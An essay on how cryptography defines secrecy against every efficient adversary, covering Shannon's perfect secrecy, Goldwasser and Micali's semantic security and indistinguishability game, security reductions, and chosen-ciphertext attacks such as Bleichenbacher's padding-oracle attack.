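# Defining secrecy against every efficient adversary, and whether harm, deception and loss of control can be defined the same way

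## What a definition of secrecy must say, and what a list of attacks leaves out

Encryption turns a message into a form that only the intended receiver can read. For most of its history, people judged a method of encryption by whether anyone had broken it. In the twentieth century, mathematicians began to replace that test with definitions. Claude Shannon gave a rigorous one in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). In the early 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave another, under which no efficient algorithm can use an encrypted message to compute anything that it could not have computed without it. Each definition specifies the attacker's power but not the method of attack, so it covers every attacker with that power, including those whose methods nobody has yet invented.

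Researchers have since tried the same form of definition on the privacy of people in databases, image classifiers, copyright, and more recently harm, deception and loss of control in AI systems. We can compare these attempts by asking which attackers each definition covers, what those attackers can see and do, what counts as their success, and what they would have achieved anyway.

### Ciphers, keys and eavesdroppers

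Suppose a sender wants to pass a message to a receiver over a channel that somebody else can tap, such as a radio link. The readable message is the plaintext. A cipher is a pair of procedures, one that turns the plaintext into an unreadable ciphertext and one that turns the ciphertext back into the plaintext. The eavesdropper sees the ciphertext too, so the receiver must have something the eavesdropper lacks. As Goldreich explains in *Foundations of Cryptography*, this is a piece of information called the key. In a Caesar cipher the key is a number from 0 to 25, and the sender shifts every letter that many places along the alphabet. With the key 3, "attack" becomes "dwwdfn".

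The procedures themselves need not be secret. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole system except the key, since "one must expect his system to be found out eventually". Auguste Kerckhoffs had stated the same principle in 1883. Replacing a leaked key is much quicker than replacing a leaked design. The key must also be chosen at random, because an enemy who knew a fixed rule for choosing keys could follow it to get the same key.

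### Why surviving the known attacks is not enough

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet, which serves as the key. There are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible keys, and a machine that tried one every microsecond would take about six trillion years, on average, to find the right one. (Shannon's figure is three trillion because he used half the true value of 26!.) A designer who knew of no attack except trying every key would have good reason to think the cipher secure.

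The cipher is still weak. Each symbol appears as often as the letter it replaces, so the most common symbol in an English ciphertext probably stands for "e" or "t". Shannon calculated that counting the letters in a 200-letter ciphertext leaves about 2 × 10¹⁴ plausible keys, or one in two trillion. The cryptanalyst can then test guesses about single letters without guessing the rest of the key. If each test could halve the remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough to find the right one, starting from all the possible keys. Mary, Queen of Scots, used a substitution cipher to plot the assassination of Elizabeth I. Elizabeth's spies read her letters, and this helped lead to Mary's execution.

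The Vigenère cipher was a response to attacks that count letters. Its key is a word, and each letter of the word sets a different shift. Under the key CAT, the sender shifts the first letter by 2, the second by 0 and the third by 19, then repeats. An "e" may turn into "g", "e" or "x", so the letter frequencies become more even. Barak's textbook chapter *Cryptography* gives the cipher's history. Vigenère described it in a 1586 book, and it became known as "le chiffre indéchiffrable" (the indecipherable cipher). Charles Babbage broke it in 1854 without publishing, and Friedrich Kasiski published a break in 1863. If the key has three letters, every third letter of the ciphertext has the same shift, so a cryptanalyst who guesses the key's length can split the ciphertext into three sets and count the letters in each. Confederate generals still used the cipher in the American Civil War, and Union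 officers routinely read their messages.

Shannon observed that designers had often built systems to withstand all the known methods of solution, only for cryptanalysts to develop new methods that broke them. He concluded that a designer needs assurance that "no method whatever will break the system easily". Long resistance is some evidence of strength, and modern cryptographers rely on it when they assume that a mathematical problem is hard. But this evidence concerns the methods people have tried, and it doesn't rule out a successful attack that nobody has tried yet. The Vigenère cipher had a very long record of failed attacks before it was broken.

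### What the definition has to fix

The alternative is to define secrecy without specifying the attacker's method. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* gives the general form: a scheme is secure if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break. An adversary here is any algorithm, person or system whose attempt to break the scheme falls under the definition. If the message is equally likely to be "attack" or "retreat", even a program that always answers "attack" is an adversary, and it is right half the time. This is its baseline, the success rate it would have without the ciphertext. An adversary that used the ciphertext to be right 51 per cent of the time would have an advantage of 0.01 over that baseline.

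Part of an adversary's power is its interface, meaning everything it can observe and do. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) distinguishes an eavesdropper who has only ciphertext from one who also has some of the matching plaintext, and from one who can choose plaintexts and see how the system enciphers them. In a Caesar cipher, for example, one letter of ciphertext leaves all 26 keys possible, but also knowing the matching plaintext letter reveals the key. A firm could choose a plaintext by sending a proposal to a competitor, which may then encipher that exact text for its headquarters.

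It is also easy to define a break incorrectly. Katz and Lindell report the answers that students usually give when asked what secure encryption means. One is that nobody can find the key, but a scheme that ignores its key and sends the plaintext unchanged would meet this definition. Another is that nobody can recover the whole plaintext, but a scheme could meet that definition and still reveal 90 per cent of an employment contract, including the salary. Even a scheme that hides every digit of the salary may reveal whether it is above $100,000.

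### Perfect secrecy

Shannon's definition closes these gaps at a stroke. Before intercepting anything, the eavesdropper considers some messages likelier than others. Write P(M) for the probability of message M at that stage, and P(M | E) for its probability once she has seen the ciphertext E. A system has perfect secrecy if

P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every ciphertext E,

whatever the probabilities were at the start. The baseline is the eavesdropper's own prior knowledge. If she was already nearly sure of the message, she may remain so, and the cipher has not failed. But nothing she does after the interception can have a better foundation than it had before.

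The smallest example, which Shannon gives, is a one-time pad for a single bit. The message is "yes" or "no". Sender and receiver have already tossed a fair coin to choose between two keys, A and B. Under key A, the sender transmits 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Under key B, the sender transmits 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose the eavesdropper initially believes that "yes" has a probability of 0.9.

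| Message | Key | Ciphertext | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | A | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| yes | B | 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| no | A | 1 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| no | B | 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

She intercepts a 0 with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. "Yes" accounts for 0.45 of that, so once she sees a 0, the probability of "yes" is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before. A 1 gives the same result. This works only if the coin is fair. If key A came up 60 per cent of the time, a 0 would raise the probability of "yes" to about 0.93.

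For a longer message, the two parties need a fresh random key bit for every bit of the message. The sender transmits 0 where the message bit and the key bit agree and 1 where they differ. Each n-bit ciphertext then appears with probability 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the message is.

This definition already covers every adversary. It places no limit on computing power and lists no attack, because the ciphertext contains no information about the message. A machine with unlimited time that saw the 0 would still have to report 0.9. However, the definition covers only the break and the interface that Shannon specified. Someone who can alter the transmission as well as listen to it can flip the bit, making the receiver read "no" for "yes" or the reverse, without learning which was sent. The pad also doesn't conceal that somebody sent a message. Shannon noticed this and proposed including a blank among the possible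 messages, so that the sender transmits something even when there is nothing to say.

### The price in key

Perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. For any ciphertext that can occur, every message must encrypt to it under some key, or an eavesdropper who saw it could rule that message out. Each message must also need a different key, because if one key encrypted two messages to the same ciphertext, the receiver could not tell which one was sent.

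Shannon also stated the bound in terms of entropy, his measure of uncertainty, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possibilities. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has about 0.47. The key must have at least as much entropy as the message. A gigabyte of unpredictable data therefore needs a gigabyte of key, which the two parties must share in advance over some safe route and never reuse. Predictable data needs less key because the sender can compress it first. Shannon estimated that English is about half redundant, so English text would need roughly half as much key per letter as random letters would.

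Making the key slightly shorter than the message greatly weakens secrecy. Barak proves that if the messages are ten bits longer than the key, there are two messages that an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can tell apart with an error rate below one in a thousand. She tries every key to see whether any of them encrypts the first message to the ciphertext she saw.

Shannon thought perfect systems were suitable for the highest levels of command, or where there are few possible messages. The Soviet Union used one-time pads on a larger scale, and making so much key was so laborious that it used some of the key twice. When two messages share a key, an eavesdropper can compare their ciphertexts to see where the plaintexts agree, because the key cancels out. The US Army's Venona project discovered the reuse in October 1943 and went on to expose hundreds of agents.

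The bound is also a problem for any large network. Diffie and Hellman pointed out that n users form (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a thousand users who want to talk privately need 499,500 separate keys. They proposed public-key encryption, in which each user publishes a key for enciphering and keeps a different one for deciphering, so that strangers can write to each other privately without meeting first. Such messages cannot be secret against Shannon's adversary, as Goldwasser (2002) notes in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*. An eavesdropper with unlimited time can run the public procedure for making keys on every possible sequence of coin tosses until it produces the published key together with its matching secret key.

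### Limiting the adversary

Practical systems use keys far shorter than Shannon's bound requires. AES-128, a standard modern cipher, protects terabytes with a 128-bit key, so an eavesdropper with unlimited time could read everything. Diffie and Hellman called such systems computationally secure and contrasted them with unconditionally secure ones. The substitution ciphertext XMD is unconditionally secure because it could stand for "now", "and" or "the", and no amount of work will settle which. A fifty-letter ciphertext usually has only one sensible reading, so the message is safe only to the extent that finding this reading is laborious.

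Cryptographers call an adversary efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time, meaning that it may toss coins and its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial. This is a polynomial in the security parameter n, typically the length of the key, which the designer can raise to make attacks harder (*Formal Models for Cryptography*). At n = 128, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs about two million of them, while one that tries all the keys needs up to 3.4 × 10³⁸. Rosulek's textbook chapter *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* (2021) notes that many schemes with n-bit keys have attacks that take only 2ⁿᐟ² steps, so a 128-bit key may provide no more than 64 bits of security.

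In Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key in public, using longer numbers adds far more work for the eavesdropper than for the legitimate user. With 200-bit numbers, the user needs at most 400 multiplications, while they estimated the eavesdropper's work at about 10³⁰ operations. Doubling the length to 400 bits doubles the user's work and, by the same formula, raises the eavesdropper's to about 10⁶⁰. That formula depended on the best algorithm then known, and Hellman later acknowledged that better algorithms had reduced the eavesdropper's work from exponential to subexponential. As with the Vigenère cipher, a mathematical problem that is hard to solve by known methods may be easier to solve by methods found later.

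An efficient adversary can always guess the key and may be right, so the definition must also allow a very small chance of success. A chance is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial in n. The chance of guessing an n-bit key, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible. It is below 1/n¹⁰ from n = 59 onwards, and it eventually stays below the inverse of any higher power of n too. A chance of 1/n² is not negligible. An adversary that can repeat the attempt about n² times, or 16,384 times at n = 128, should expect to succeed. The definition concerns only what happens as n grows, and Goldwasser warns that a function can meet a definition of this type and still be entirely feasible to invert on inputs of, say, 512 bits.

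The limited definition covers fewer adversaries than Shannon's and tolerates a small failure rate. No one has proved that any cipher with a key shorter than its messages meets it. Such a proof would settle a famous open problem, because if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve (the case P = NP), no such cipher could exist. Shannon had already considered relying on the enemy's labour in 1949. He proposed measuring practical secrecy in man-hours and building ciphers that could be broken only by solving a problem known to be laborious, though he conceded that he could not define these ideas precisely enough to prove theorems about them. Since Shannon's definition already offered a guarantee against all adversaries, without naming any attack, more than thirty years before Goldwasser and Micali, we need to explain what limiting the adversary added.

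## Encryption that hides all partial information: Goldwasser and Micali, 1982–1984

The definition of secrecy against an adversary with limited computing power grew out of a problem about playing cards. In *Mental Poker* (1979), Shamir, Rivest and Adleman asked whether two potentially dishonest players could play a fair game of poker without any cards, for example over the telephone. They proved that no protocol can be fair if the players have unlimited computing power, and gave one for players whose power is limited. In their protocol, Bob encrypts all 52 cards under a secret key, shuffles them and sends them to Alice. She returns five, which he decrypts as his hand. She picks five others for herself, encrypts them again under her own key and sends them to Bob, who removes his encryption and returns them with only hers. This works only if the two layers of encryption can be removed in either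 order.

Exponentiation has that property. The players agree on a large prime p and on a number x for each card. A key is a secret number k that has no factor in common with p − 1, and the encrypted card is xᵏ mod p, the remainder after dividing xᵏ by p. Nobody knew an efficient way to find the key.

Richard Lipton noticed that this encryption reveals whether each card's number is a square modulo p, meaning that it equals w² mod p for some w. Since p − 1 is even, k must be odd, and raising a number to an odd power never turns a square into a non-square or the reverse. With p = 11, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The key k = 3 encrypts the square 4 as 9, which is also a square, and the non-square 2 as 8, which is also a non-square. Anyone can quickly test whether a number is a square modulo a prime, so Alice learns one bit about every card in Bob's shuffled deck. If the aces happen to be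 squares, she can deal squares to herself and the other cards to Bob.

The players could block this attack by using only squares to represent the cards. But Coppersmith, in *Cheating at Mental Poker*, described two more ways to cheat if the scheme was implemented carelessly. One works when p − 1 has a small prime divisor. If 3 divides p − 1, for example, encryption also preserves whether a number is a cube. In the other, the cheater pads the names of the cards with random-looking bits of his own choosing. A designer who blocked these attacks one by one would, like the inventors of the Vigenère cipher, have no assurance against the next attack.

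### What a trapdoor function leaves exposed

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, found the same fault in public-key encryption generally. The standard tool was a trapdoor function, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can efficiently invert. In the RSA system of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, the function raises the message to a public power modulo N, the product of two secret primes. Michael Rabin's variant squares the message. Goldwasser and Micali compared encrypting this way to covering one's face with a handkerchief. The wearer's mother will still recognise him, and strangers can still see his height and hair colour.

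The mother's case corresponds to messages of a special form. A function may be hard to invert on random numbers but easy to invert on English sentences. Rabin's proof that decoding his scheme is as hard as factoring N doesn't cover this possibility. To factor N = 77 by his method, someone squares a random number, say 2, and gives the result, 4, to a machine that can decode. Modulo 77, the number 4 has four square roots, which are 2, 75, 9 and 68. The machine's answer doesn't depend on which root was squared, so half the time it returns 9 or 68. Either one reveals a factor of 77. For example, 9 − 2 = 7.

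Now suppose the machine can decode only English sentences. A user who squares a sentence gets the same sentence back and learns nothing about N, but one who squares a random number gets no answer if none of its four roots is a sentence, which is almost certain. Goldwasser and Micali pointed out in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) that such a machine could decode every real message and still not help anyone factor N by Rabin's method.

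Goldwasser notes that an RSA ciphertext reveals partial information about the message to anyone who sees it. The information is the message's Jacobi symbol, a value of +1 or −1 that can be computed without the factors of N. This is another form of Lipton's leak, since RSA also raises the message to an odd power.

Choosing a better function cannot solve the problem if the same message always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a firm encrypts a salary under its bank's public key. An eavesdropper can encrypt $1, $2, $3 and so on under the same key until she gets the ciphertext she intercepted. If the salary is a whole number of dollars up to a million, this takes at most a million encryptions, and she never has to invert the function. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, made the same point about any small set of messages, such as the numbers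 from 0 to 10. Even if nobody could guess the message, the eavesdropper learns some property of it, such as whether its encryption ends in a 0. Sloan conceded that this property is not interesting, but it is still a property of the message, so a deterministic scheme cannot hide everything.

A single bit is the easiest message to guess, and Gilles Brassard had asked how to send one securely with a public key. Putting the bit at an agreed place in a long random number and encrypting the number may not hide it, because a function can be hard to invert and still reveal the bit in that place. For example, exponentiation modulo a prime, for a suitable base g, reveals the last bit of the exponent, because gˣ is a square exactly when x is even. Donald Johnson suggested using a 100-bit number whose first seven bits specify which of the other 93 positions holds the message. If the function revealed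 those seven bits and any one of the other 93, an eavesdropper would guess the message correctly about 50.5 per cent of the time.

### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali therefore replaced "hard to invert" with a stronger requirement, semantic security. Somebody draws a message m at random from a set of messages whose probabilities everyone knows. Let f(m) be any fact about the message, such as whether a salary is above $100,000. A person who sees no ciphertext does best by always naming the likeliest value of f(m), and is then right with probability

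p = maxᵥ P(f(m) = v).

The adversary A gets the public key e and a ciphertext c of m. The scheme is semantically secure if, for all message probabilities, every f and every efficient A,

P(A(e, c) = f(m)) ≤ p + ε(n),

where n is the security parameter and ε is negligible. If 70 per cent of employees earn less than $100,000, anyone can be right 70 per cent of the time by always guessing "less". With the ciphertext, no efficient adversary can do noticeably better. The adversary may even choose f after seeing the public key.

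Goldwasser later gave a version that compares two algorithms. For every efficient algorithm A that is given the ciphertext, there must be an efficient algorithm B that computes f(m) almost as often without it. B is given the length of the message, so the definition allows a ciphertext to reveal that length.

The function f "needs not be polynomially computable, or even recursive", so the definition covers functions that no algorithm can compute. One such function treats the message as a computer program and returns whether the program ever stops. In 1982 Goldwasser and Micali had covered only yes-or-no properties that are easy to compute, and their proof assumed that all messages were equally likely. They dropped both limits in 1984, so designers no longer have to list the secrets worth keeping, just as they don't have to list the attacks.

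### The indistinguishability game

It would be hard to check semantic security directly, because it covers every possible fact and every set of message probabilities. Goldwasser and Micali gave a second definition that is easier to work with. Cryptographers now usually state it as a security game, a procedure with a rule for deciding whether the adversary has won:

1. A referee generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
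2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The referee tosses a fair coin to choose b = 0 or b = 1, encrypts m_b and gives the adversary the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses b, and wins if the guess b′ is correct.

The adversary's advantage is P(b′ = b) − 1/2. The scheme passes if this is negligible for every efficient adversary. A deterministic scheme fails because the adversary can encrypt m₀ and compare the result with the challenge ciphertext.

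The game involves only two messages and a coin, but a scheme passes it exactly when it is semantically secure. The proof that every semantically secure scheme passes is short. If an adversary can win the game with some m₀ and m₁, and a sender sends only those two messages, each half the time, then the adversary can use the ciphertext to guess which message was sent and be right more than half the time. Without the ciphertext, it would be right only half the time, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

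The other direction is harder to prove. Suppose an adversary computes f(m) from the ciphertext with probability noticeably above p. If its answers had the same frequencies for every message, it could not beat p, so there must be two messages for which it gives some answer v with noticeably different frequencies. Goldwasser and Micali showed that such pairs are common enough to find by random sampling. A player can then submit such a pair in the game and check whether the adversary answers v. The player never has to compute f, so the proof works even if f is uncomputable.

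### Encrypting a bit as a square or a non-square

Goldwasser and Micali built a scheme that passes by using the same property that had marked the cards, which is whether a number is a square. Squares modulo a prime are easy to recognise. When N is the product of two primes, a number is a square modulo N only if it is a square modulo both primes, and nobody knows an efficient way to check this without the factors. Carl Friedrich Gauss discussed the problem in 1801.

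The receiver picks two primes, keeps them secret, and publishes their product N together with a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. To send a bit, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with N, then sends r² mod N for a 0 or yr² mod N for a 1. Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so that N = 77. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Neither list contains 6, so y can be 6. With r = 2, a 0 is encrypted as 4 and a 1 as 24.

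| r | Ciphertext of 0 | Its remainder modulo 7 | Ciphertext of 1 | Its remainder modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 54 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 73 | 3 |

The receiver divides the ciphertext by 7. A remainder of 1, 2 or 4 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 3, 5 or 6 means it was 1. Each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts even with this tiny N, so an eavesdropper who encrypts her own 0 will probably get a different number from the one she intercepted. Anyone can factor 77, so a real N would have hundreds of digits.

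The choice of y matters because of the Jacobi symbol, which is +1 for a number that is a square modulo both primes or neither, and −1 if it is a square modulo only one. Every ciphertext in the scheme has the symbol +1, so computing it does not help an adversary. If the receiver had published y = 3, which is a square modulo 11 but not modulo 7, every ciphertext of a 1 would have the symbol −1 and anyone could read the message.

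The scheme is inefficient because it turns each bit of the message into a number as long as N. With a 2,048-bit N, a one-kilobyte message becomes two megabytes. Goldwasser notes that she and Manuel Blum later dealt with this problem.

Goldwasser and Micali also used the scheme to repair the card game. Each player publishes a shuffled deck in which each card is six bits, encrypted with its own N. To take a card from Bob's deck, Alice has to learn the factors of that card's N without revealing which card she wants. For every card, she sends Bob the square of a random number together with a Jacobi symbol, and he returns a square root that has that symbol. If N = 77 and her number is 2, she sends 4. The roots 2 and 75 have the symbol −1, while 9 and 68 have the symbol +1. If she doesn't want the card, she asks for −1 and learns nothing new. If she does, she asks for +1, receives 9 or 68, and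 can factor 77. Bob can't tell whether she wanted the card, because he doesn't know whether she started from 2 or from 9. After the game he can check that she took only the cards she was entitled to.

### From an adversary to a solver

The proof of security is a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful adversary into a solver of a problem believed to be hard. Here, that problem is distinguishing squares from non-squares modulo N among numbers with Jacobi symbol +1.

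Suppose that a program guesses single encrypted bits correctly 51 per cent of the time. Running it on a particular number q may not reveal whether q is a square, because q may be among the numbers it gets wrong. Goldwasser and Micali solved this by multiplying q by the squares of random numbers. If q is a square, the products are random squares, and if q is a non-square, they are random non-squares with the symbol +1.

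A program that is right 51 per cent of the time must answer "square" at least two percentage points more often for squares than for non-squares. So the solver runs it on a million disguised copies of q, and then on a million numbers that the solver has made by squaring. If the two rates of "square" answers are within one percentage point of each other, the solver concludes that q is a square, and otherwise that it is not. This procedure is right at least 98 per cent of the time, and larger samples make it more reliable. So for any given N, if an efficient program has even a small but steady advantage on random numbers, the problem is easy for every number.

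Hiding each bit separately does not always hide the whole message, as the reuse of one-time pads showed. The Goldwasser–Micali scheme does hide the whole message because it uses a fresh r for every bit, as the following argument shows.

Any two 1,000-bit messages can be linked by a chain of at most 1,001 messages in which neighbours differ by one bit. If an adversary can distinguish the two ends with an advantage of δ, it must distinguish some pair of neighbours with an advantage of at least δ/1,000, because the differences along the chain add up to the difference between its ends. Somebody who wants to know whether q is a square can use q as the encryption of the bit where those neighbours differ, encrypt the other 999 bits with the public key, and take the adversary's guess as the answer. So if no efficient adversary has an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ against one bit, none of comparable running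 time has an advantage above 1,000 × 2⁻⁸⁰, or about 2⁻⁷⁰, against 1,000 bits.

The scheme's security depends on the unproved assumption that recognising squares modulo N is hard. The only known way to do it is to factor N first. Goldwasser calls such reductions a "double edged sword" because either the scheme is secure or breaking it gives mathematicians an efficient algorithm they have long wanted. The reduction lets people concentrate on this one old problem rather than on every conceivable way of extracting information from a ciphertext.

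### The four parts of the definition

Both of Goldwasser and Micali's definitions, like Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy, specify an adversary class, an interface, a winning condition and a baseline.

| | Perfect secrecy | Semantic security | Indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary class | everyone | every efficient algorithm | every efficient algorithm |
| Interface | a ciphertext | the public key and a ciphertext | the public key, a choice of two messages, and a ciphertext of one of them |
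| Winning condition | any change in the probability of any message | a correct value of f(m), for any f | a correct guess of which message it was |
| Baseline | the probabilities before interception | the best guess without the ciphertext | 1/2 |

Polynomial time is a suitable limit on adversaries because reductions use the adversary as a subroutine. If the adversary takes n³ steps and the reduction runs it n² times, the total is about n⁵ steps, which is still polynomial. An efficient adversary therefore always gives an efficient solver for the underlying problem, which contradicts the assumption that none exists. A fixed limit of n³ steps wouldn't guarantee this, because the reduction could exceed it. Polynomial time also doesn't depend on the machine, since ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. A designer therefore doesn't need to know what hardware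 the adversary owns.

Quantum computers are probably an exception. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time, and a large enough quantum computer running it could break the Goldwasser–Micali scheme. But a designer could keep the definition, count polynomial-time quantum algorithms as efficient, and look for another scheme that meets it. Goldwasser remarks that the definitions still make sense if "easy" and "hard" mean something else, such as linear and quadratic time, though the proofs may no longer work. For example, a reduction that runs a linear-time adversary n times takes quadratic time in total, which would no longer count as easy.

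An eavesdropper can write her program after she has seen the public key. The user can't learn how long to make the key from a theorem that every program fails once the key is long enough, because the required length may differ for each program. For this reason Goldwasser and Micali modelled the adversary as a family of circuits, with a separate design for each key length, although they noted that essentially the same proofs would work for ordinary programs.

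Limiting the adversary made it possible to meet a definition like Shannon's in practice, with a short key and even with a public one. Perfect secrecy would require every message to produce the same ciphertexts with the same probabilities. In the Goldwasser–Micali scheme, every ciphertext of a 0 is a square and every ciphertext of a 1 is a non-square, so the two sets don't overlap. An adversary with unlimited time can factor N and win the game every time, but if the assumption is true, an efficient adversary does barely better than tossing a coin.

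Goldwasser reports a theorem that one-way functions exist if and only if efficient algorithms can produce pairs of distributions that differ greatly but that no efficient test can tell apart. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and nobody has proved that any exist.

### Whether it was the right definition

Nobody can prove that an exact definition matches an informal idea, but it is some evidence of a match if different approaches lead to definitions that the same schemes satisfy. Andrew Yao had proposed a third definition of secure encryption, based on information theory. Sloan showed that all three were essentially equivalent, in a thesis that included joint work with Micali and a proof by Charles Rackoff.

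Yao's definition measures how much a ciphertext helps to compress a message. Alice wants to send Bob a long series of messages using as few bits as possible. Encryption is secure in Yao's sense if giving both of them the ciphertexts doesn't reduce the number of bits Alice has to send.

Rackoff's proof shows how a small leak would reduce the number of bits Alice must send. Suppose she has a million random yes-or-no messages and an adversary can guess each from its ciphertext with 51 per cent accuracy. Alice sends Bob 999,999 bits, each stating whether two neighbouring messages are the same. This leaves two possible series of messages, each the opposite of the other. Bob runs the adversary on all the ciphertexts and chooses the series that agrees with more of its guesses, which is almost certain to be the correct one. The ciphertexts have saved Alice one bit, so the scheme fails Yao's definition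 too.

Sloan also found that the definitions had not been equivalent in their original form, because Goldwasser and Micali had let the key generator see the probabilities of the messages in advance. Suppose the key generator is told that all n-bit messages are equally likely, and produces a scheme that encrypts every message securely except all zeros and all ones, which it sends unchanged. An adversary in the indistinguishability game can choose those two messages and always win. But a random message is one of the two with a probability of only 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, so they give an adversary almost no help in computing a fact about a random message. The scheme is therefore still semantically secure, and it also satisfies Yao's definition.

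The repaired definitions require a scheme to be secure for all message probabilities without knowing them in advance. This includes the case of a sender who uses only those two messages, so the flawed scheme fails all three definitions. Sloan described the original differences as minor technical choices, but anyone who needed to send the message of all zeros would have had no secrecy.

He also pointed out that the order in which the message and the key are chosen matters. If Bob generates a new key after Alice has decided what to send, it makes sense to require security for every message. If Alice looks up his key in a public directory, her message may depend on it, and in principle could even be Bob's decryption key. Goldwasser and Micali's reduction doesn't cover that case, so the definition for directories covers only messages that somebody could efficiently compute from the public key.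 The three definitions are equivalent within each setting, but the requirements differ between the two settings.

The three definitions describe the adversary's success differently, as computing a fact, telling two messages apart or saving bits. Their equivalence is therefore good evidence that the winning condition and the baseline are not arbitrary. It is much weaker evidence about the interface, because all three assume a passive eavesdropper and would share any mistake in that assumption.

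The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a more general way to judge such a definition in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He held that a concept that replaces a vague one should be similar to it, exact and fruitful, and as simple as those three aims allow. Semantic security does well on exactness because it states each of its four parts mathematically, although Sloan's counterexample shows that early versions could be exact and still differ from one another. Its equivalence to the game helps with simplicity. Semantic security is closer to what people mean by secrecy, but the game is easier to use in proofs, and a cryptographer can switch freely between them.

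The clearest success of indistinguishability is that it could be used to define other concepts. Goldwasser describes how Yao used the same idea to define pseudorandomness. A sequence of bits is pseudorandom if no efficient test can tell it from coin tosses. An efficient program that uses such bits in place of real coin tosses must then behave in almost the same way, because any noticeable difference could be used to tell the two apart. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also used indistinguishability to define zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

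Similarity is harder to judge. Goldwasser compares ideal encryption to an opaque envelope that anyone can fill but only the recipient can open. The definition fits this comparison well when the adversary only looks at the envelope, except that it allows encryption to reveal the message's length. But people also expect an envelope to protect a letter from someone who handles it, and Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged in 1982 that their scheme was not secure against an adversary who altered messages or used the receiver's decoding equipment.

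## Error messages and timing: attacks through channels the definition omitted

Goldwasser and Micali's definition covers every efficient algorithm but gives each one only a public key and a ciphertext. Someone attacking a real computer can often also send it messages of her own, read the replies and time them. A proof of semantic security doesn't apply to an attacker who uses what she learns this way, even if she does very little computing. Three attacks published between 1996 and 2009 used such channels without solving the mathematical problem on which the encryption depended.

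### Error messages as answers

In the 1990s many programs used RSA with PKCS #1, a standard that fixes the format of a message before encryption. The formatted block starts with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random non-zero bytes, a zero byte, and the data. The random bytes make the encryption non-deterministic. The receiver decrypts the block and checks its format, and some servers sent back an error message if the format was wrong.

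*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that these error messages were enough to decrypt any ciphertext. If c is the encryption of m, anyone can make an encryption of s × m by multiplying c by sᵉ, where e is the public exponent. The attacker sends the product to the server. If no error comes back, s × m mod N must start with the two fixed bytes, so it lies in a narrow range that she knows.

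Suppose N = 9,797 and the correctly formatted messages are the numbers from 200 to 299. The attacker has intercepted an encryption of 234, but she knows only that the message is one of these 100 numbers. She tries the multipliers 33, 34, 35 and so on, and the server rejects all of them until she reaches 43. She now knows that 43 times the message leaves a remainder between 200 and 299 when divided by 9,797. Only 233 and 234 fit, with remainders of 222 and 265 respectively. Her twelfth query uses the multiplier 127, which would give a remainder of 200 if the message were 233 and 327 if it were 234. The server rejects it, so she knows the message is 234.

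Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would take about a million queries for a 1,024-bit N. It took between 300,000 and two million in his tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, which he ran against his own simulation of a server. The weakness also existed in real products. Hal Finney examined three servers that used SSL, the protocol for secure web connections, and only one checked the whole format without revealing the result in its error messages. SSL required the sender to prove that she knew the encrypted secret, but only after the server had reacted to the format.

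Sending the same error message for every failure may not be enough. Some programs check a signature only if the format is correct. They take longer to reject a correctly formatted message, so an attacker who measures the response time can still learn whether the format was correct.

### The chosen-ciphertext game

Cryptographers had known for years that it was dangerous to decrypt messages for strangers. Koblitz and Menezes (2004) recount in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* that Ron Rivest noticed this soon after Rabin proposed encrypting by squaring. Rabin's proof shows how to turn any method of decoding his ciphertexts into a method of factoring N, and a receiver who decrypts messages on request gives an attacker such a method. An attacker who can get ten numbers of her choice decrypted will factor N with 99.9 per cent probability, and can then read everything sent to that receiver.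 But Bleichenbacher observed that people often dismissed this type of attack as theoretical, because it seemed to need a receiver who handed out complete decryptions.

The stronger definition simply gives the adversary those decryptions. It uses ideas from Naor and Yung and from Rackoff and Simon to add two rounds of questions to the indistinguishability game:

1. Before choosing m₀ and m₁, the adversary submits any ciphertexts it likes. For each, the referee returns the message, or a rejection if the ciphertext is invalid.
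2. After receiving the challenge, the encryption of m_b, the adversary may submit further ciphertexts, but not the challenge itself. Only then does it guess b.

A scheme is secure against chosen-ciphertext attack if every efficient adversary has only a negligible advantage, even with access to a decryption oracle before and after receiving the challenge ciphertext. The oracle decrypts any ciphertext the adversary submits except the challenge itself.

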